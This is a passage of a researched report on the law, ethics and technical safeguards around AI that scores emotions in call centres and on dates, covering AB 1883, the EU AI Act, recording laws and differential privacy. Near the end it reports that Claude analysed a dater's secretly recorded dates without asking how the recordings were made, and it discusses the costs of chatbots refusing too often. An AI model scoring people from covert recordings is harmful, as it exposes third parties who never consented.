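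The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. Suppose a company scores 100 agents who each take 40 calls a day. If each agent counts as one violation, the company could owe up to $50,000. If each scored call counts, it could owe up to $2 million for one day. Paying the first amount might cost less than changing suppliers, but a company facing the second would stop scoring calls.

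### What legislators took out

The bill began as a much wider attempt to limit surveillance at work. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators removed rules on facial recognition and on inferences from the way someone walks. They also dropped bans on inferring that workers were engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union, and on inferring characteristics such as religion or disability. Later drafts no longer protected independent contractors.

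A change in wording may matter more for chatbots. An intermediate draft banned tools "capable of" inferring emotions. Any general-purpose chatbot can do that, so an employer who bought one to summarise meetings might have broken the law without asking it about feelings. The final text applies only when the employer uses the tool to infer emotions. The narrower rule is fairer, but it makes violations harder to prove, because the evidence may be a single sentence in a supervisor's chat history.

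Workers and their unions also lost the right to sue for damages that earlier drafts would have given them. California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*, a page by one of the bill's opponents, reports that the bill's author, Isaac Bryan, removed that right in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can still bring cases and seek court orders and punitive damages. But a later amendment lets the Commissioner enforce the law but no longer requires it, and an agency with too few staff may not do so often.

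The final text of AB 1883 still provides that "an employee" may recover a penalty, although the clause that authorised employees to sue is gone. California's earlier Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue on the state's behalf over many violations of its Labor Code. AB 1883 adds to that code and does not mention the earlier act. Lawyers for employees will probably argue that employees can use the act to enforce AB 1883, and a court will have to decide.

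### Was the narrower law a good bargain?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments about an April draft of the bill. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, said that software now owned by Verint had monitored call-centre agents for the insurers MetLife and Humana to make sure they sounded happy and receptive, and had reported to supervisors which agents needed the most prompting. This is an advocate's account, but it describes what agents fear, which is that coaching prompts will be used to rank them.

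The federation also warned about Perceptyx, a company that analyses surveys and other information from employees. The federation said Perceptyx claimed it could produce a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups were most likely to unionise. Another supporter, the campaign group Oakland Privacy, argued that California's general privacy law gives people rights to know about and correct data but doesn't cover public employers or small companies.

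Business groups replied that the bill would cover ordinary equipment, such as security cameras that keep recording during a strike and servers that store emails about unions along with all the others. They also wanted to keep tools that detect shouting, calls for help, unsafe driving or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Associations of cities and counties worried about key cards and office chat.

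The amendments resolved most of these objections. They removed the clause on protected activity, so the objection about strikes no longer applies. Labelling a speaker "angry" would be an inference about emotion, but detecting a loud voice is not. Software that looks for bullying by managers could therefore flag a threat or an insult, provided it didn't also estimate what the manager felt.

These changes left workers with less protection. An employer could still use AI to predict who is likely to join a union, as long as it didn't infer anyone's emotional state, although federal labour law may limit how it uses the prediction. The final law is precise enough for an employer to follow, but it doesn't cover this kind of prediction, one of the uses that its sponsor found most alarming. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) nevertheless declared victory when Newsom signed it.

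### Who may record a conversation

American recording laws predate automatic scoring and also protect people outside work. Federal law and most states, including New York, let one participant record a conversation without telling the others. About a dozen states require everyone to agree. Federal law does not allow secret recording when the person records in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong, such as blackmail, but this exception does not cover recording a date just to find out whether it went well.

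California requires the consent of all parties before anyone records a confidential communication, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 per violation and up to a year in jail, and the person recorded can sue for $5,000 per violation. But a conversation isn't confidential if the speakers could reasonably expect that someone might overhear or record it. Two people talking quietly at a corner table therefore have a stronger claim to confidentiality than two people shouting across a crowded bar.

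If most people came to assume, as Michelle Lim does, that others are recording them, this test would make it easier to defend a recording as something the other person should have expected. If enough people recorded everyone, they could therefore weaken the protection of those who don't want to be recorded.

Calls across state lines usually have to meet California's stricter rule, which requires everyone's consent to recording, if a Californian is on the line. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a brokerage in Georgia that had recorded Californian clients, although Georgia allows recording with one party's consent. A New Yorker who secretly records a video date with someone in Los Angeles should expect the same rule to apply.

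None of these rules covers scoring. If both people on a date agree to a recording, the recording law doesn't stop one of them from asking a chatbot whether the other was attracted to him. California has one old exception, which requires express written consent before anyone uses a system that examines voice stress to judge whether a person is telling the truth. An app that rated how sincere a date's compliments sounded might fall under that rule, but one that rated attraction probably would not.

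### Is the software company eavesdropping?

Software companies make it harder to say who is a "party" to a conversation. If an agent's employer records a call on its own machine, the machine is only a tool. An outside company that receives the audio may also count as a tool, or it may count as a third party listening in.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's contact-centre software listened to their calls. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Other judges have required evidence that a company used the data for its own purposes. This difference matters to companies that sell interaction scores, since nearly all of them could use customers' recordings to improve their models.

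Lawsuits over AI notetakers, which record and transcribe meetings, raise the same question. In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, alleging that its notetaker had recorded him on a video call without his agreement and that the company used such conversations to train its software. Brewer was on the call with someone who had an Otter account, but he didn't have one himself. The July 2026 lawsuit against Granola, the app used in the New York dating case, makes similar allegations.

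These are allegations, and the companies can argue that the customer who starts the recording is responsible for getting everyone else's consent. That would let the company profit from the recording while the customer takes the legal risk. If the courts accept the argument, users will need to ask before recording any meeting or date. Otherwise, the companies will have to find a way to get consent from people who have never heard of them.

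### Illinois and the voiceprint

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, scans of the eye, face or hand, and *voiceprints*, measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. Before collecting any of these, a company must explain in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep them, and get a signed release. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it breaks it intentionally or recklessly. Since 2024, a person whose voiceprint a company has collected many times in the same way can recover only once.

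A score for boredom doesn't identify anyone, so the law might not cover a system that measured only pitch and loudness. But a system that scores a meeting has to match each remark to a speaker, and some do this by learning what each person's voice is like. That step may create a voiceprint. In December 2025, Katelin Cruz sued the notetaker company Fireflies.AI on this theory, alleging that its software had collected her voiceprint during a meeting although she had no account.

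The law gives employees limited protection, because its definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". The call-centre worker who said that signing was "all-in-or-nothing" would therefore have given valid consent in Illinois, if the form contained the required information. Banks and other financial institutions covered by federal privacy law are exempt, so the law does not cover many call centres. A separate Illinois law requires employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews.

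### Five cases

| Case | In the EU | In the United States | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer scores a worker's friendliness from her voice | Probably banned, except for private training | Probably banned in California from January 2027; legal in most states | Whether friendliness is an emotion or a way of behaving |
| An employer infers a worker's feelings from typed chat | Not banned; high-risk from December 2027 if used to evaluate staff | Banned in California from January 2027 | Whether "negative sentiment" describes the message or its writer |
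| An employer predicts customers' satisfaction and rates an agent by it | Not banned; callers must get notice if the software uses their voices | Unclear in California | Whether California protects agents only from inferences about themselves |
| A dater secretly records a date and has it scored | Outside the AI Act; recording is a crime in some countries | Legal to record in New York; probably a crime in California | Whether the conversation was confidential |
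| A dating app scores attraction on video dates | Legal with notice and explicit consent; high-risk from December 2027 | Depends on recording and biometric laws | Whether the scores reveal sexual orientation |

Scoring customer satisfaction offers employers a way round both bans. An agent may not notice much difference between losing a bonus because she sounded cold and losing it because software rated her customers as annoyed. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines permit scoring customers' emotions as long as the software analyses only the customer. From December 2027, this use will be classed as high-risk, both because it infers emotions from a voice and because it evaluates a worker. The software must then meet accuracy standards, but the agent can't refuse to be evaluated this way.

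California's wording may be stricter. It bans using a tool "on employees" to infer "an individual's" emotional state, and a customer is an individual. Recording the call also captures the agent's words, so the tool is arguably being used on the agent while it infers the customer's mood. The narrower reading is probably better, since legislators were trying to protect employees from having their emotions inferred, and Barnes & Thornburg also describes it as a ban on inferring an *employee's* emotional state. But the legislature wrote "employee" elsewhere in the same section of the code and "individual" here, and a court might give weight to that difference.

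### Does engagement count as an emotion?

The first case in the table depends on whether friendliness is an emotion. Scherer's typology classes it as a stance, so a seller could argue that its friendliness score is legal. Courts are unlikely to treat a psychologist's classification as decisive, so they will need another way to decide what counts as an emotion.

The AI Act's preamble lists "satisfaction" as an example of an emotion, but not engagement or attraction. The Commission regards the list as incomplete and wants "emotions" read broadly. Its 2025 guidelines also treat inferring students' interest and attention as a banned use in education, which suggests that an employee's engagement would count as an emotion too.

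The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes *intentions* as well as emotions, and software that estimates whether someone wants a second date is inferring an intention. The duties of notice and high-risk compliance should therefore apply to a dating app that scores attraction, whether its makers call attraction an emotion or an intention. But the workplace ban mentions only emotions. Taken literally, it would stop an employer from using voices to detect unhappiness but not plans to resign, though software could hardly detect such plans without some attempt to detect unhappiness.

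Sellers have a better argument about friendliness scores. The preamble excludes merely detecting obvious expressions, such as a smile, a raised voice or a whisper, unless the software uses them to infer an emotion. A company could claim that its score describes how an agent comes across, not what the agent feels. Retorio used a version of this argument for its coaching software. The argument is at least partly right for models trained on observers' ratings.

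If courts accepted the argument, a company could avoid the ban by having weaker evidence that its score measures feelings. The ban would cover a company that trained its model on agents' own reports, which give it some basis for claiming to detect their feelings. But if a company trained its model on the impressions of a few online workers, it could call the score a description of behaviour and sell it freely. A supervisor would probably use both scores in the same way.

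A better test would be whether the score gives the employer a description of the recording or a claim about the worker's state of mind. Anyone with the recording can check "She spoke for 70% of the call and interrupted twice", whereas "She was 40% engaged" is a claim about her state of mind, even if the product's brochure calls it "vocal energy". Burger King's count of "please" and "thank you" would pass this test, and so would coaching an agent to slow down. A friendliness score would fail unless its makers could say exactly which words and sounds it counted and the employer used it only as that count.

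The Commission could settle much of this without waiting for a court. Its transparency guidelines rely on its guidelines on high-risk systems to define emotion recognition, and the May 2026 version of those was still a draft. If the Commission added examples covering an engagement score, a friendliness score and a mood inferred from a transcript, most companies would have the guidance they need. A binding answer would require a national court to ask the Court of Justice whether "emotions" in the workplace ban includes a state that the software attributes to a worker from how she sounds to others. That question might arise if an agent challenged a warning based on a low friendliness score.

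California's Labor Commissioner could publish an interpretation of "emotional state" before the law takes effect in January, and say whether the ban covers inferences about customers. Otherwise, the question will have to be settled when an employer first contests a penalty. That may take years, because workers have probably lost the right to bring such cases, and they would have had the most reason to do so quickly.

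## Can design and company rules prevent misuse?

Where the law allows scoring, the scored person's protection depends on how the software works and on rules that companies set for themselves. Researchers have proposed safeguards of both kinds for more than 20 years but have tested few of them on real users.

### What researchers have asked companies to promise

In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts* (2004), Reynolds and Picard suggested that designers of emotion-sensing software should offer users an *ethical contract*, a short statement of who will see the data, what they will use it for, and how the software detects emotions. The idea comes from contractualism, the view that moral rules must be justifiable to each person they affect.

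They tested the idea with an online questionnaire about imaginary music and news services that sensed people's feelings through a camera and a pressure-sensitive mouse. Half the participants, chosen at random, also read a contract. On a scale from 1 (privacy "completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"), the average rating was 2.6 without the contract and 3.4 with it. The contract did not significantly affect whether participants would use the service.

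Only 64 of the 125 responses were usable. The published statistics also seem to treat each person's four answers as coming from four different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A bigger problem is that, for the contract, people had to imagine a month of use in which the service kept every promise. Real users seldom know whether a company has kept its promises, so the study mostly shows that people feel better about a promise when they know the company has kept it.

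Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, divides responsibility between the software's developer and its operator, the organisation that uses it, so that neither can blame the other. The developer must show that the software measures what it claims to and treats different groups fairly. The operator must stick to a stated purpose, look after the data and check what happens in practice. For example, a Glasgow call centre that bought software trained on American voices would have to demand evidence that it worked on Scottish voices, and give the developer data to test it with.

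Ong's strictest condition is that the person whose emotions the software reads must gain more from it than they lose. Taken literally, this would rule out most scoring for appraisals, since the agent bears the risk and the employer gets most of the benefit. But Ong later asks how to weigh a job applicant's risk against an employer's benefit and leaves the question open, so the framework is least clear about the people who most need its protection.

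The 12 guidelines in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, by Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, are more practical. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, want software to treat emotional states as private by default and to get agreement from users and bystanders before it measures anything. They also prefer it to report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness", because an observer can check whether someone's eyes are closed. They admit that a free choice is hard to guarantee in hiring or exam monitoring, and suggest that in hiring the software be used to help interviewers conduct better interviews.

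Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, lists 50 considerations but deliberately doesn't say whether anyone should build such systems. Some are more political than the questions in the other proposals, such as whether a system will shift power from those who have a lot to those who have less. Mohammad also warns against "ethics washing", or attention to ethics for the sake of appearances. A company can use the list itself this way by answering all 50 questions without changing anything.

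A company that wants to commit to firmer rules can adopt the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024) from IEEE, the engineers' professional body. It covers software from development to decommissioning. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer could require it in a contract. In February 2026 IEEE approved an extension for general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant or "co-pilot", which brings the standard closer to covering the chatbots that people ask about their dates.

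Other recent proposals mostly repeat older advice. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction*, a 2025 overview, recommends human supervision, clear explanations, and using the software as an aid and not as a substitute for human relationships. The ethical impact statement in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (2026) warns that such systems can be biased. It also reports that participants gave written consent and had their names replaced with codes. These steps protect the people in the study, but they don't bind a company that later uses the method on its staff.

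### Hiding the words but not the tone

Technical safeguards can be stronger than promises because they limit what anyone can do. The simplest is to calculate the score on the phone or headset that made the recording, so the audio never leaves the device. If Kyle, the New York dater, had transcribed and analysed his dates entirely on his own laptop, no software company would have received the women's words, but he would still have recorded them secretly. In a call centre, a headset could still send the supervisor a score without sending the audio.

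Another method is to discard the audio immediately and keep only a few measurements. *An open-source sensor platform for analysis of group dynamics* (2019) describes a badge that filters out most sound above about 340 hertz (cycles per second) and then takes 700 readings a second. Capturing a tone requires more than two readings per cycle, so the badge loses the higher frequencies that distinguish most words. *Deep Neural Network Voice Activity Detector for Downsampled Audio Data* (2021) describes a similar system, whose badges send only the average loudness for each twentieth of a second.

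Those loudness readings cannot be used to replay a conversation or produce a transcript for a chatbot, but they still help show who spoke, when and for how long. Madan's speed-dating models used measures of that kind to predict attraction. Discarding the audio also means that a call-center agent scored low for "interrupting customers" cannot play back the call as evidence that the customer interrupted her.

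A compromise is to keep a recording of such low quality that listeners can't make out the words. Liu, Vunderink and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?* by reducing recordings from a noisy social event to various numbers of readings per second. At 1,250 or fewer, a standard speech recogniser got more than 98% of the words wrong, compared with about 10% at high quality.

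The researchers then simulated an attack, using software that guesses the missing high frequencies. This helped the speech recogniser somewhat, but most of the words it recovered were ones like "the" and "and", which reveal little. Six people also listened to restored clips. For clips from the event at 1,250 readings a second, they wrote down about three words per clip, with a longest run of about two. At 2,000, they wrote down about 15, with a longest run of eight.

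This is a problem because software could reliably detect when someone was speaking at the noisy event only at about 2,000 readings a second or more. Liu and colleagues conclude that 2,000 is a reasonable setting for such events, but that conclusion seems generous given what their listeners heard. They also acknowledge that the method is "not a comprehensive solution" and that a better attack might recover more.

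Low-quality audio has an advantage over encryption because people can listen to a sample and hear what it reveals before they agree. But it protects only their words. The pitch of most voices is well below the cut-off, and the researchers who use such recordings want to keep pitch and turn-taking to study social behaviour. The method therefore protects people much better from a supervisor hearing a private remark than from software rating them as bored.

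Cameras have a similar problem. In *ConfLab*, Raman, Vargas-Quiros and colleagues (2022) recorded 48 volunteers at a networking event during a scientific conference in France. They hung ten cameras about 3.5 metres above the floor, where they would mostly film the tops of people's heads, and gave everyone a badge that recorded movement and low-quality audio. Participants consented when they registered and later received a report on their own networking.

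Even without sound, software that combined people's posture on video with their badges' movements could detect whether someone was speaking, with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance). The badges' movements alone gave 0.81, so switching off the microphone doesn't hide the pattern of a conversation if everyone is wearing a motion sensor.

The overhead view also didn't make anyone anonymous to the research team. Four more cameras at the corners could see faces, and the team photographed each participant holding a numbered badge to match people to their data. Much of the protection therefore came from rules about access. The university's ethics committee advised against sharing the corner videos, and other researchers must sign a licence limiting the data to academic use.

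### Deleting scores and keeping them private

Ong wants people to be able to have their data deleted, as do Hernandez and colleagues. Deletion protects against a later breach or a new owner with different plans, but it works only if the company finds every copy, including any it sent to a supplier. It can also conflict with fairness, because an agent who wants to dispute a warning needs the recording that led to it. An employer could keep recordings and scores until the appeal deadline and then delete both.

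Showing results only to the scored person would prevent more of the harms that workers describe. Hernandez and colleagues start from the position that data about emotions is for a person's own use and reflection. A supervisor who can't see an engagement score can't put it in an appraisal or ask an agent to explain it. But as with opting in, the employer must be unable to tell who uses the software. Otherwise, a supervisor could ask to see the agent's screen.

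Under this rule, an app that estimated how attracted a woman was to the man recording her on a date would have to send the estimate to her instead of him. She already knows how attracted she is, so hardly anyone would buy the app. This suggests that its value lies in revealing what other people have chosen not to tell the user.

### What a team's average gives away

Even if an employer asks only for average scores, a change in an average can reveal one person's score. Suppose a team of eight has an average engagement score of 6.0 out of 10. One person leaves, and the other seven, whose scores haven't changed, average 6.3. The eight scores added up to 48 and the remaining seven add up to 44.1, so the person who left had a score of 3.9.

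The manager can work out the missing score from the two averages alone. The same subtraction works when someone joins the team or takes a week's holiday. A rule that hides averages for groups smaller than five wouldn't help, since both groups are larger than that. Rounding both averages to one decimal place would help a little. The missing score could then be anything from about 3.2 to 4.7, but the manager would still know it was low.

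*Differential privacy* is a mathematical way to prevent this, and Hernandez and colleagues recommend it for emotion data that a company has to share. The software adds a random number to each average before anyone sees it. In the standard method, the typical size of that number is

noise scale = range / (*n* × *ε*)

where the range is the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores, *n* is the number of people, and *ε* (epsilon) sets how much privacy to give up. One person can move an average by at most range/*n*, so the formula makes the noise large enough to hide the largest difference that any one person could make. With *ε* = 1, changing one person's score can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely or as unlikely as before. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy and more noise.

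For the team of eight, the noise scale at *ε* = 1 is 10/8, or 1.25. If the manager tries the subtraction on two noisy averages, multiplying each average by the team size also multiplies its error. The estimate of the missing score then has a standard deviation of 20 points on a ten-point scale, so the score of the person who left is well hidden.

Unfortunately, the published team average would be wrong by more than one point about 45% of the time and by more than two points about 20% of the time. A manager couldn't reliably tell a team at 6.0 from one at 7.0, let alone notice a change from 6.0 to 6.3.

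| People in the group | Noise scale at *ε* = 1 | Chance that the average is wrong by more than one point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 45% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Practically none |

An employer could reduce the noise for the small team by raising *ε*. Getting the scale down to 0.1 would require an *ε* of 12.5, which gives little privacy because changing one person's score could then make a result about 270,000 times as likely. A manager can also cancel out much of the noise by averaging a year of weekly reports, so the software has to add more noise to every report.

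Differential privacy therefore suits a company that wants to know how 1,000 agents feel about a new shift system, but not a supervisor who wants to know how one team feels. Someone trustworthy must also hold the individual scores, unless each agent's headset adds noise before sending its score. In that case, even the average for 1,000 people would typically be off by almost half a point.

Average scores can also harm a group without identifying anyone in it, which is why Mohammad calls for attention to *group privacy*. For example, if the night shift's average score falls after a pay announcement, an employer that fears a union drive could single out that shift for closer monitoring.

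### Rules for managers

Workers mainly fear that managers will use scores to punish them, so the most direct rule is to forbid that use. Ong's example of function creep shows why a company should decide how it will use data before collecting any. A bank starts reading customers' emotions to "better understand" them, uses the results to improve service, and eventually tries to predict who will repay a loan.

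A ban on using scores in discipline is hard to enforce if supervisors can see the scores. A supervisor who dislikes an agent's engagement score can warn her and give lateness as the reason. The employer could check for this by comparing equally punctual agents. If those with low scores got more warnings, the scores would probably be influencing discipline. Hiding the scores from supervisors would be simpler.

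Agents also need a way to challenge a wrong score. Mohammad cites an argument that this is more valuable than an explanation of how the software works, and recommends tools that let people change the input and see how the result changes. An agent could cut out the 40 seconds when her computer froze and see whether her engagement score rose. If it did, she would have good evidence that the software had scored the delay as boredom.

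A person should then review the call. Hernandez and colleagues point out that even experts can defer to software, so the reviewer should listen and write down a judgment before seeing the score. This works well for behaviour, since anyone can check whether an agent interrupted a customer, but badly for feelings. An employer that accepted an agent's word about whether she was interested would not have needed the software, yet her word is the best evidence of it.

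For audits, Ong suggests copying the US government's long-running tests of face-recognition software, in which companies submit their products and officials measure how accurate they are for different groups. Similar tests could show that a voice score is too low for people with a particular accent. They would not show how managers use the score, so someone would also have to inspect each employer's records of who opened which scores and what happened next.

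Workers could do some of that inspection themselves. Ong proposes that companies appoint "consumer advocates", employees who take the scored person's side and ask managers how they would feel about being scored. These advocates could probably stop a careless project, but as employees they would struggle to stop a profitable one. IndustriALL asks for unions to have the right to object, and a union with that right would depend less on the employer's goodwill than an advocate does.

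Nearly all of these safeguards have the same weakness, which is that the organisation they restrain can usually remove them.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Evidence from use | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Leaks and reuse by software companies | No trial in the works above | The app's maker, with an update |
| Discarding audio | Replay of private remarks | Working badges, but no measure of misuse | Whoever controls the badge's software |
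| Low-quality audio | Exposure of words | Real events and a test with six listeners | Whoever sets the recording quality |
| Overhead cameras | Recognition by face | One event with 48 people | The organiser |
| Deletion | Breaches and later reuse | No trial in the works above | Anyone who keeps a copy |
| Results for the scored person only | Discipline and pressure to explain | Personal reports at one event, none at work | The employer or its supplier |
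| Team averages | Judging individuals | Vendors offer them; simple subtraction can defeat them | Anyone with the individual scores |
| Added noise | Working out a person's score from averages | Mathematical proof, but no workplace trial above | Whoever sets *ε* |
| Consent from everyone recorded | Secret recording | Little evidence on how freely people agree | The person recording |
| No use in discipline | Unfair warnings and dismissals | No trial in the works above | Management, unless a law or agreement binds it |
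| Appeal | Wrong scores | No trial in the works above | Management, with the same exception |
| Outside audit | Biased or invalid scores | Used for face recognition | The company, if audits are voluntary |
| Worker representation | Rules that suit only the employer | Mixed: BT's union did not prevent close monitoring | Management can dismiss an advocate more easily than a union |

Design limits differ from company rules mainly in how well they protect past conversations when a company changes its mind. If a company lowers its recording quality today and raises it next year, most of the words spoken this year can't be recovered. But next year's managers can still open this year's recordings if the company only promised not to.

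### When companies withdraw features or refuse requests

Some companies have withdrawn facial-analysis features. Futurum Group's *Emotional Recognition Tech* relays a *Washington Post* report that more than 100 employers had used emotion-recognition technology from HireVue, which sells video interview software, to evaluate more than a million job interviews. ManageEngine (2025), itself a software vendor, reports that HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021 after a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, and that Google, Microsoft and Nielsen also retired features that inferred emotions from faces.

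These withdrawals show that companies respond to pressure, but the change may be smaller than it looks. The complaint against HireVue also objected to software that favoured certain speaking styles and tones of voice, and a company can stop analysing faces but continue to score both. More recently, general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini, which scored rapport in the Japanese drugstore study, have made a dedicated feature unnecessary, so a company can retire an emotion detector and still sell a model that will do the same job on request.

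The companies that run these models could refuse to score people who haven't consented. Some already set conditions for their customers. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* require every commercial product built on its expression-recognition software to follow the ethical guidelines of a related body, The Hume Initiative. Such a rule gives the provider grounds to cut off a customer who breaks it, but the provider can't tell from the sound of a voice alone whether the speaker consented.

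A stricter system could score a recording only after detecting spoken consent from every speaker. That would stop careless users and probably many dishonest ones, but a determined user could splice in an old "yes" or paste in a transcript, which has no voices to check. They could also run a different model on their own computer, where no provider sees the request.

The wording of the rule also matters. Kyle asked Claude about his own performance, so a rule against scoring other people without their consent might not have stopped him. A rule against analysing secret recordings would have applied to him if he had told the truth about how he made them. None of the accounts of his dates mentions Claude asking how he made the recordings.

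Refusing too often would also do harm. A woman who pastes in her partner's messages and asks whether he sounds threatening can't get his permission first, and she may need the answer urgently. A provider could allow questions about threats but refuse to estimate how attracted a date was. Wrongly refusing a question about a threat could put someone in danger, whereas a dater can ask the other person.

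Researchers could test chatbot providers' rules without recording anyone. They could write several dozen fictional transcripts and submit each one to the leading chatbots in three versions, saying that the other person had agreed, that she didn't know, or nothing about consent. If the chatbots scored her as often when told she didn't know as when told she had agreed, the rules would not be protecting her. The test should also include requests for help from people who are being threatened, to show whether chatbots that refuse to score dates also turn away people in danger.
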